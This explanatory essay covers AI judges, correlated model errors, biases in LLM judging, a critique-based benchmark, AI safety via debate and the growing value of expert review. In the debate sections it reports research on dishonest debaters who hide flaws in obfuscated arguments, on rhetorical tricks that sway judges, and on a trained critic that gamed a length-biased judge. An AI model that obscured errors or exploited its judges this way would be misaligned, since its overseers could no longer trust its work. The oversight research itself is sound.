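The savings that Dorner and colleagues measured were often well below the limit. On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat responses, adding an AI judge helped less than doubling the number of human labels would have, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped, but the gain was still less than that from doubling the labels for models about as strong as the judge. These models are now old, but the theorem also applies to new ones. It is most restrictive for the newest and strongest model, because there may be no better model to judge it.

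The limit rises if the judge is more accurate. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, human labels can go up to 4 times as far, and if it makes a tenth as many, up to 20 times. The judge doesn't have to be a stronger model, because judging can be easier than answering. Given a reference answer, it may only have to compare two numbers, and with the right tools it can run a program or look up a citation instead of relying on memory. Dorner and colleagues also suggest training a specialised judge where there is plenty of labelled data. But somebody still has to supply correct reference answers or training labels.

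*SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents respond to a computer break-in, shows how much a detailed rubric can help. It divides each task into checkpoints, and AI judges' scores on these correlated at 0.96 with a human expert's. If the correlation were that high among a single model's outputs, the AI scores could make a set of human labels as useful as one almost 13 times as large. The correlation for a single model may be lower, since differences between strong and weak models can raise the correlation across all of them. As with the physicians' rubrics, agreement between graders doesn't show that the rubric is complete.

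### Mistakes that models share

A judge is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the model it grades, because it will accept those wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

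Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Wrong answer keys may explain part of this, because two accurate models that both give the right answer to a question with a wrong key count as sharing a mistake. Both leaderboards used questions from the MMLU family, and the original MMLU is known to contain errors. But wrong keys probably don't explain the whole pattern, since weaker models also shared far more mistakes than chance would produce.

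When Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge and graded others against its answers, the scores overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones. A weaker model gets credit for mistakes it shares with the judge, while a stronger model loses credit wherever it is right and the judge is wrong. The ranking is therefore least reliable for models better than the judge.

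In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine AI judges graded free-text answers without a key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Excluding models made by the judge's own company therefore doesn't remove the favouritism.

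Evaluators often hope that a panel of judges will cancel out individual mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority verdict of 100 people served as ground truth. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth is roughly:

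*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, less often than its best member at 84.2%.

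The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of them. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. If a developer sent only disputed cases to people, about one in eleven of the undisputed verdicts would therefore be wrong and go unchecked. Kohli had deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the verdicts counted as wrong are reasonable readings. But by the same measure, human annotators' verdicts on this dataset were worth 5.8 votes, so ambiguous sentences probably don't account for all of the overlap in the judges' errors.

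Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two judges both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *c*, the rate is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *c* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Two judges that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% if their errors were independent, but 3.7% if the correlation were 0.3. In one test, which read verdicts from the models' internal activity, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because about half of the overlap came from the judges' individual error rates. Replacing the second judge with a more accurate one could easily help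 more than replacing it with one from another company.

Gorbett and colleagues used models' ordinary yes-or-no answers on three datasets and found that between 8% and 37% of the claims two models both accepted were false. The models answered in one word without reasoning first, and half the claims in the datasets were false. Judges that reason before answering and review mostly correct work should do better, but nobody can tell how much better from their agreement alone.

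Gorbett and colleagues can find some of these shared mistakes without human labels by asking judges about both a statement and its opposite. If two judges both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", each must be wrong about one of them. But if both accept only the false statement, we can't tell their verdicts apart from those of two correct judges. Without labels, we can therefore prove that some agreed verdicts are wrong, but we can never rule out that all the consistent ones are wrong too.

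### Biases that can be measured and biases that can't

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average, so it doesn't show which individual answers the judge overrated. Developers who use a judge to choose the best answers, or to reward a model in training, still have to deal with the judge's biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases and found several even in strong judges. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that judges favour their own model family even when the criteria are objective.

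Evaluators can easily detect a judge's preference for the answer in a particular position by showing it the same two answers in both orders and checking whether its verdict changes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts and the stronger MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7%. The order has to vary for the same pair, because *BayesJudge* (2026) found in simulations that showing each pair in only one order confounds a preference for the position with a preference for the answer.

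A preference for length is harder to measure, because evaluators can't swap the lengths of two answers without rewriting them. Suppose a judge's choices fit a score of 7 for a long answer and 5 for a short one. The long answer may be worth 7, or it may be worth 5 and the judge adds 2 for length, or it may be worth 4 and the judge adds 3. The verdicts would be the same in all three cases.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that no number of ordinary comparisons can separate a judge's bias towards longer answers from a real link between length and quality. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every possible size of length bias fitted the data equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. Statistical methods meant to remove length bias from such comparisons rely on the assumption that length and quality are unrelated. If longer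 answers are in fact better, perhaps because they include necessary steps, these methods will penalise them.

Adding judges doesn't solve this if they share the preference. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how people and AI judges rated the wordiness of responses. The AI judges' ratings correlated with actual length at 0.87, and the people's at 0.44. A panel of such judges could agree closely and still measure something other than what people mean by wordy.

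Xu and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content. If the two versions are equally good, any consistent preference must come from the presentation. This works only if the rewriting leaves the quality unchanged, which is easier to ensure for a list of facts than for a proof or a contract.

The other is to have people label a few answers and apply the correction only if it brings the judge closer to their labels. With ten or more labelled answers, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 decisions, but the data were limited, so the true rate could be as high as 6%. The correction made a large difference for five cheap judges and almost none for the strongest ones, so evaluators should test the particular judge they plan to use.

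## Asking people to settle one disputed step

Human labels can correct an AI judge only if the labelers can tell right answers from wrong ones. Few readers could do this for a 50-page proof, but many could check one alleged error in it. Suppose page 12 relies on the claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*. The claim holds for every value from 0 to 39, so a reader who tries a few will probably believe it. If a critic suggests *n* = 40, the reader only has to calculate that 1,600 + 40 + 41 = 1,681 = 41 × 41. The number 40 is a witness, like the badly sorted list that proves a sorting program is faulty. The reader still has to confirm that the proof needs the claim, but doesn't have to understand all the other pages.

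Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, build a benchmark on such checks. They designed it for a situation in which at least one of four conditions holds:

- People can't reliably write questions that challenge the best models.
- They can't verify a proposed reference answer.
- They can't evaluate a whole answer.
- They can't tell whether a question is difficult or just ambiguous.

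The second condition already holds for the questions in Humanity's Last Exam that reviewers had to leave as uncertain.

### A benchmark without an answer key

In this benchmark, models write the questions, answer them and criticise one another's answers. An answer counts as correct if no critic raises an objection that a checker can confirm with a fixed amount of effort. Marro and colleagues call such an answer "critique-resilient". Whether an answer meets this definition depends on who the critics and checker are and how much effort the checker can spend.

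A model could make its rivals fail by asking nonsense, so each model also has to answer its own questions. All the other models then look for faults in the question and the answer, and one confirmed fault removes the question. These rules also exclude any question that the model asking it can't answer, however interesting.

The remaining questions go to the other models. The author of a question has to accept each answer or object to it in one of three ways:

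| Objection | Example of a witness | Result if the objection is valid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer is incorrect | A counterexample to one of its claims | The answering model loses |
| The answer is too obscure to check | A major step with no justification | The answering model loses |
| The question is ill-posed | Two readings that lead to different answers | The question is dropped |

Without the second kind of objection, a model could protect a wrong answer by leaving out the steps where the error would show.

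The author and the answering model then debate the objection for up to five turns each, and the other models vote on it. A unanimous verdict stands. Otherwise, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science read the objection, the evidence and the debate, and decide. They can use any tool, including language models. In one dispute, the answering model had confused two ways of measuring the size of a mathematical operator, and admitted the mistake. Five of the six voting models upheld the objection. GPT-3.5 voted against it, although it wrote in its explanation that the objection was valid.

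Marro and colleagues convert the wins and losses into a ranking with this formula:

chance that an answer survives = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*β* − *α* − *δ*))

Here *β* is the strength of the answering model, *α* is the usual difficulty of the author's questions, and *δ* is how much harder this question is than usual. If *β* is 2, *α* is 1 and *δ* is 0, the answer has a 73% chance of surviving. If *δ* is 1 instead, the chance falls to 50%. The method estimates all three numbers from the results, so nobody has to label a question as easy or hard.

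But *α* also depends on how well the author spots mistakes. An answer can survive either because the question was easy or because the author missed an error, and the result is the same, so a careless critic looks like a model that writes easy questions.

### Eight models on mathematics

Marro and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, on 44 areas of mathematics. Each model had up to five tries at writing a valid question in each area. The four strongest models succeeded in all 44, and GPT-3.5 succeeded in 8. The models then made 1,897 attempts to answer one another's questions. The models that wrote the questions accepted 1,201 answers and objected to 618. The voting models settled nearly all of these objections, and only 44 disputes over answers reached people. Including disputes over questions and disputes from preliminary experiments, people settled 186 disputes in about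 90 hours, or roughly half an hour each.

The models' answering scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with their results in three mathematics competitions. The scores also predicted 92% of outcomes on questions left out of the calculation, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome. The comparison with the competitions was a fairly easy test, because the models' results in one of them ranged from 6% to 96%, and almost any sensible exam would separate the strongest from the weakest. The four best models all scored between 89% and 96% in that competition, so it provides little evidence about whether the new method ranks them correctly.

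The researchers also had each of the eight models replace the people who settled the last disputes. With three of them, including GPT-3.5, the ranking of the answering models stayed the same. With the other five, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.976, which for eight models means that two adjacent models swapped places. The human decisions on answers had affected only 44 of the 1,897 results, so even a careless adjudicator could hardly have changed the ranking. The test therefore provides little evidence that a weak adjudicator is good enough.

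In a separate, more informative check, Marro and colleagues used the stronger GPT-5.4 as a reference and found that GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of questions correctly but agreed with the reference on 95% of critiques. Judging a critique therefore seems much easier than answering the question, at least in mathematics and to the extent that GPT-5.4 is reliable.

### What an answer proves by surviving

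If an answer survives, we know only that these critics didn't find a fault that the checker could confirm. In the main test, each answer had just one critic, the model that wrote the question. People verified some of the disputes, but no person looked at the 1,201 answers that the authors accepted, so those answers are not human-verified ground truth.

Some of the surviving answers must be wrong. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same questions and judged that the answers in 160 pairs (4.2%) contradicted each other. If it was right about a pair, at least one of the two answers is wrong. The contradiction rate was 14 to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models.

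Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer errors go undetected as models improve. That is probably part of the explanation, but strong models also tend to make the same mistakes, and identical wrong answers don't contradict each other. A developer can have new critics check the old answers later, which may reveal errors that the first critics missed.

### Errors without a witness

The method works less well where an answer can be wrong without containing any particular error. Suppose an AI writes a history essay arguing that high bread prices, rather than political agitation, caused a city's riots one spring. If the price records it cites are from the following summer, anyone can check the dates. But if every fact is right and the essay gives too little weight to the agitators, no single passage proves it. A critic can produce a pamphlet that the essay ignored, but it takes a historian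 who knows the period to decide how much the pamphlet matters, and the method was supposed to avoid such broad judgements.

A business plan has the same problem. If it promises 300 deliveries a day from two vans that can each make 60, a critic can point to the contradiction. But if it overestimates demand, a critic may be unable to show the error until the company has tried to sell the product, so the benchmark's rules would count the plan as correct.

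The rules would also favour vague plans, because "strong demand" is harder to refute than "300 orders a day". A critic could call the vague plan obscure, but the judges would have to agree on how precise a plan should be. Marro and colleagues accept that their method may not suit subjective work, and they tested it only on mathematics. The method could still catch factual errors in the essay or the plan before an expert reads the whole thing.

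### From one objection to a debate

Before this benchmark, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them argue in front of a weaker judge. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each agent learns to win, so it has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The proposal relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

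*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large change to a program. One AI writes the code, and another claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the calculation step by step, and the second disputes a step where the code calls a library (a package of ready-made code). The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. A person can settle the dispute by looking up which version is installed, without reading the rest of the code.

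Narrowing a dispute this way takes few rounds, even when the argument is long. If an argument has 1,024 steps and the critic can always say which half contains the error, ten rounds are enough to reach a single step. Irving and colleagues describe the advantage using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need. A judge with limited time who reads an answer and its proof can settle problems in a class called NP, whose correct "yes" answers have short proofs. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. PSPACE includes working out who wins the board game Hex from a given position on a board of any size.

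In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras drop the assumption that debaters are perfect, which would require unlimited computing power. They prove that, in several settings, an honest debater can win with little more work than solving the problem takes, and that the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the work is. For example, a developer training a model to write legal contracts would need to show people only a fixed number of sentences from each contract.

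A fixed number of human judgements isn't necessarily a small one. People's judgements vary, so one version of the protocol samples many judgements of the disputed step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates a formula that gives millions of samples if *K*, a measure of how strongly small errors in the steps affect the result, is 1. The theorem shows how the number of samples grows, but it shouldn't be used to estimate how many people a developer should hire.

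The honest debater also has to write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can be infeasible even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Debaters can avoid this by expanding only the disputed part, as in the software example, but then the critic has to know which part to dispute.

Holland and colleagues raise a different concern, which applies even if the verdict is right. A debater can usually win honestly in many ways, and it can choose among them for reasons of its own. For example, an AI that correctly defends a hospital's new scheduling software might take all its examples from a rival supplier's failures. The judge would reach the right verdict on the software but also come away with a poor opinion of the rival, even though the debate wasn't about the rival.

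### A flaw that nobody can find

The most serious objection to debate came from an experiment with human debaters and judges. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an example about prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She and her opponent, Bob, can use a fast test to learn that the number has factors, but no known method on an ordinary computer finds them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which. If only one is false, he has a one in ten chance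 of choosing it. If Alice divides the chosen range into ten, and then does so once more, his chance of reaching a range that contains a factor is one in a thousand. Otherwise the debate ends in a range with no factors, and Alice appears to be right.

A factor would be a perfect witness, since a judge could check it with one division. But a witness to an error helps only if a critic can find it. The same problem would affect Marro and colleagues' benchmark, where an answer survives if critics can't find its flaw.

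In their reply, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still have Alice, the "prover", divide the claim into parts, but Bob, the "estimator", now only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, instead of choosing the false one. In the prime number example, he can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. His estimates already imply that Alice's original claim is false.

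Alice now has to choose a part and say whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. She can't find the flaw either, so she will probably choose a part that is true. Bob gave it a 90% chance of being true, so he is off by only 10 percentage points. Her reward is proportional to his error. If she divides that part into ten and hides the flaw again, he will be off by about 1 point. Hiding a flaw from both debaters therefore gains her almost nothing. The proof gives Bob somewhat more computing power than Alice so that she can't reliably find mistakes in his estimates.

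However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by expressing a little doubt about many of their parts. An honest prover is sure to win only with a "stable" argument. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρ* × *ε* chance of being wrong, where *ρ* is a fairly small number. Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works. Somebody would have to overturn 15 of the 60, or a quarter, to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4. In a chain of 100 steps that all have to be right, a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to fail, so *ρ* is 100. Many mathematical proofs are chains of this kind.

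If the prover divides the claim over three levels, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/256 when *ρ* is 4, but only 1/100,000,000 when *ρ* is 100. A reward that small would be hard to detect in training. The theorem's limit on Bob's computing also grows about eightfold with each extra part, so Alice can't make an argument more stable just by adding many separate pieces of evidence at one level.

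Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these limits because the protocol errs on the side of caution. It may reject a correct but fragile argument, but an honest estimator can still win on average against a dishonest prover. An earlier version of the argument for the protocol had an error in its definition of stability, which three of its authors found and corrected.

### Whether debate helps people judge

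The theory assumes that people judge the final step correctly. The best recent experiment tests the simpler question of whether reading a short debate helps non-experts choose between two claims. Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people for several versions of this experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The claims concerned little-known scientific and technical subjects, and about half the participants began with a false general belief about their subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

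| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One AI adviser, assigned a right or wrong answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one person judging | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements after debate are statistically significant but less impressive than they look, because guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy. If the debate had only confused people into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 50%, more than half of the single-judge gain. The single judges' percentages fit a group of 92 people, which is small enough that guessing could also have produced 57.6% by chance. The voting results are more encouraging. Letting groups discuss the debate before giving their final answers brought no further improvement.

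Reading the debates did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

An earlier study gives debate somewhat stronger support. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 in 896 sessions. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. The adviser did the most damage when it argued for a false answer to people who had started out right, only 49% of whom were still right afterwards.

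People can also judge critiques instead of a debate. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on difficult mathematics questions. People got 44% right on their own, 69% when they compared two AI answers, 70% when they also compared two AI critiques of those answers, and 66% with a further layer of critiques. The AI alone got 63% right, so most of the improvement came from seeing its answers, and the extra layers added little.

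None of these experiments reduced a long argument to a single step, so they don't test the most promising part of the theory, but they do test its assumption that a judge will favour the better argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption with 369 people who judged debates about detective stories. One side sometimes used a rhetorical trick, such as technical jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may be less misleading. However, training a debater to win would also select for tricks that change verdicts.

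Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise the solutions, with a weaker AI as the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the critic at first wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. With a limit of up to 150 words on objections, the judge stayed accurate for much longer than in training without a critic. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with an answer key. But a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

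People may recognise an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with help from an AI judge whose output contained planted errors. They agreed with the planted errors much less than with the correct output, but revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right. Marro and colleagues' benchmark avoids this problem by asking people only whether an objection is valid. If they say it is, the answer automatically loses, so nobody has to reconsider an overall rating.

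## Why expert checking gains value and what threatens its supply

Debate can reduce what a person has to judge to a single step, but somebody still has to be able to judge that step. Catalini and colleagues argue that such people are becoming more valuable. AI makes work cheap to carry out, they say, but the work is of little use until somebody has checked it. Checking requires experience that takes years to acquire, so as the amount of work grows, each hour of an experienced person's time should be worth more.

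Their model expresses this in a formula for effective labour:

(expert time × experience)^(1 − *α*) × (measurable work)^*α*

Expert time is time spent steering and checking. Measurable work is what people do themselves plus the verified output of agents, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each part matters. If *α* is ½ and measurable work quadruples, an extra hour of expert time adds twice as much as before. This result depends on the formula multiplying the two parts, which assumes that no amount of machine work can fully replace the experts. Catalini and colleagues chose the formula as a simple baseline. If AI could do the checking too, more output might make experts less valuable.

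### Ten security reports a day

We can test the premises on one example, curl, a free program for transferring data with many billions of installations. Outsiders send its maintainers reports of possible vulnerabilities, which are faults an attacker could exploit. In September 2025, curl's lead developer wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) that its seven-person security team was getting three or four reports a week. According to his newsletter *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026, about ten arrived every day during one stretch of that month.

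According to the website CoClaw, Stenberg estimated in July 2025 that each report took three or four members of the team between half an hour and three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. At the old rate, the reports took the team 5 to 48 hours a week. At ten a day, they would take 15 to 120 hours a day, and seven people working on nothing else for eight hours could supply only 56. The true load is probably in the upper part of that range, because the estimate dates from 2025, when the team could quickly dismiss most reports. The slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), give a time of hours to days per issue, with better reports taking longer.

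The reports have become better. In the first half of 2025, about 5% described a real vulnerability. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April 2026 the share was 15 or 16%, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Together, these increases give the maintainers about six times as many vulnerabilities to understand, fix and publish. This work is now wearing them out, as junk reports did in 2025.

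curl's maintainers can't skip checking vulnerability reports. Real vulnerabilities go into a public catalogue called CVE, and if the maintainers refuse to list one, the finder can appeal and someone else will list it, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026).

Much of the checking also takes experience. AI tools can now write code that reproduces a fault, so it is often easy to see that something goes wrong but hard to decide whether it matters. Many reports describe a bizarre sequence of options that no real application is likely to use. In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 findings. As of Stenberg's 14 November newsletter, the maintainers considered five of them vulnerabilities and almost all the rest ordinary bugs. Picking out the five took people who know how others use curl. That advantage may not last, since a model could learn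 this too.

Companies face the same imbalance in their own software. Stenberg's slides quote Contrast Security on an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time each, reviewing them all would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Reviewing only the 1,000 findings marked high-severity would cost about $36,000. The half hour seems to be assumed rather than measured, and Contrast Security has a reason to quote large numbers because it sells security tools. But curl's own review times are longer than half an hour per report.

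Part of the increase in bug reports may be temporary. A developer of HAProxy, another widely used internet program, replied to *High-Quality Chaos* that the project was working through a long backlog, including bugs more than ten years old, and might get fewer reports afterwards. Stenberg also expects the reports to slow eventually. Security experts' time might therefore be unusually valuable for only a few years.

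### Conferences and textbooks

Reviewers can't permanently catch up with research papers, because authors can always write more. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the last two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. Its public list of submissions has 1,665. With 99 people on the programme committee, that is nearly 17 papers per member, compared with 8 at the old volume. ICLR, the machine-learning conference where Gan found that the number of reviews had kept pace with submissions, went from 20,000 papers to 60,000 in a year. At four reviews per paper, it now needs 240,000 reviews instead of 80,000.

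STOC used to rely on authors to judge whether a paper was good enough to submit. The committee expects less restraint from people who can produce a paper by querying a model, without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. STOC now limits each author to five papers, publishes every submission under its authors' names, and requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work on camera. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but the STOC instructions allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

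The video moves some of the work back to the authors, who have to spend time on every paper they submit. The rule makes sense for a conference, where the audience expects speakers to answer questions. The video can show whether an author understands a proof, but the quality of the talk doesn't establish whether the proof is correct, so somebody still has to check the mathematics. Reviewers may use language models to help, and making the papers public lets them do so without breaking confidentiality.

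A single expert can run out of time sooner than a committee. Donald Knuth, who wrote the reference work *The Art of Computer Programming*, has long relied on volunteers to find mistakes in it. But in *Recent News* (2026), he announced a temporary moratorium because AI had brought "more reports than I can possibly handle". Some of this help is clearly useful. The same page credits a reader, assisted by Claude, with finding a serious bug in a program he put online about 25 years ago.

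### Why a valuable check may earn nothing

Few of these reviewers earn more as demand for their time grows. CoClaw reports that curl's bug bounty, which rewarded people for finding vulnerabilities, paid out over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities between 2019 and January 2026, or about $1,150 each. The money went to the people who reported the vulnerabilities, not to those who assessed the reports. The prizes for Humanity's Last Exam likewise went to people who wrote questions. A buyer can easily count bug reports or exam questions, but checks are harder to value because their benefit is often a problem they prevented.

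Everyone who uses curl benefits from the maintainers' checks, whether or not they pay. Companies that can avoid paying usually do, and Stenberg's slides describe open-source projects in general as understaffed, underfunded and overworked.

Firms may decline to pay for worthwhile checks when other people bear much of the damage from errors. Suppose 5% of an agent's outputs contain an error that does $1,000 of damage, and an expert can catch every error for $30 per output. Each check prevents $50 of damage on average, which is more than it costs. But if customers and strangers bear 60% of the damage, the check saves the firm only $20, so the firm will skip it. Using more agents would increase the total damage without raising the expert's pay.

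Some expert knowledge is expensive, but isolated figures such as those prizes or an oncologist's $500 an hour can't show whether pay is rising. The supplier's employee, who saw far more demand for material to train models than for benchmarking, gives a better idea of what AI companies want from experts.

Higher pay could also reduce the amount of checking. In Catalini and colleagues' formula, the cost of a check rises with the expert's wage and falls with the expert's experience. A specialist with twice a generalist's experience and three times the wage therefore costs 50% more per check. They call this "verification cost disease" and expect it to leave some high-stakes work unchecked. On the formula alone, though, the firm should hire the generalist, who takes longer but costs less per check. Cost disease is a real danger only where the generalist can't do the check however long it takes,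 and the formula doesn't account for that case.

### Where the next experts come from

Junior staff usually learn a trade by doing its routine work, which is also the work that agents take over most easily. Catalini and colleagues call the result the "Missing Junior Loop". Their equation for it says that experience grows by:

learning rate × education^*γ* × practice^(1 − *γ*) − loss rate × current experience

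Practice is the time people spend doing measurable work, plus any simulated practice, weighted from 0 to 1 by how realistic it is. The number *γ* is high for skills people learn mostly from theory and low for those they learn by doing. Education and practice are multiplied together, so a person who only studies never becomes an expert.

Suppose a trainee lawyer spends 40 hours a week reviewing contracts, and an agent takes over 30 of them, leaving a quarter of the practice. If *γ* is ½, the trainee learns half as fast as before, and if *γ* is 0.2, about a third as fast. Firms could stop training juniors and see no shortage of people to check the agents' work for a long time. If a profession lost 5% of its experience each year through forgetting and retirement, and replaced none of it, half would be left after about 14 years.

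The equation doesn't count time spent checking agents' work as practice, so in the model nobody learns from it. But a trainee who looks for mistakes in a contract an agent drafted, and then hears from a senior lawyer which ones they missed, surely learns something. Whether the loop breaks at all may depend on how much people learn from checking compared with doing the work. If juniors learned just as much from checking, their tasks would change but they could still become experts.

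The best-known data on junior jobs come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses payroll records from the American company ADP to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The first version, from August 2025, found that these workers' employment had fallen by 13% relative to comparison groups, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. The November version put the decline at 16% and found it concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting the worker. The latest revision, with data up to June 2026, puts young workers' employment in exposed occupations 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of less-exposed workers of the same age. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the records contain no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

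This is the pattern that the Missing Junior Loop would produce, but AI may not be the only cause. MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) raises the possibility that firms were correcting for the hiring boom after the pandemic. Adjusting for firm-wide changes doesn't rule this out, because a firm that had hired too many junior programmers might cut back on them in particular. But such a correction should fade with time, and the gap was still widening in mid-2026, which makes this less convincing as the whole explanation.

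Other data are less worrying. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a government household survey to examine unemployment in June, July and August 2026. The rate for recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the result.

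Both findings can be true. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now manages a restaurant is employed, but isn't on a software firm's payroll or learning to review code. The payroll study is therefore more relevant to the supply of future checkers. But neither study measures what people have learned, so a young programmer who lets an agent write all the code would still count as employed in both.

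### Experts who train their replacements

Experts who are already working may also undermine their own position. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse", and their equation for the growth of knowledge is:

research productivity × existing knowledge × research time + capture rate × time experts spend steering and checking

The first part is ordinary research, which builds on what people already know. The second is a by-product of checking. When a lawyer corrects a clause in an agent's contract, the firm can record both versions and train the next model on the difference. Once the model stops making that mistake, the lawyer is useful only for catching rarer ones. More knowledge also makes tasks cheaper to automate, so the lawyer's corrections help the agent get closer to doing the lawyer's job.

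As written, the second part of the equation doesn't depend on experience. An hour of a trainee's corrections adds as much knowledge as an hour of the best lawyer's, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which firms want rare expertise. The equation also makes the curse less important over time. Suppose knowledge stands at 100, research adds 5% a year, or 5 units, and experts' corrections add another 5. By the time knowledge reaches 1,000, the same amount of research time adds 50 units a year, while the corrections still add 5. The corrections might determine what happens to one occupation, but by this equation they would eventually contribute little to automation as a whole.

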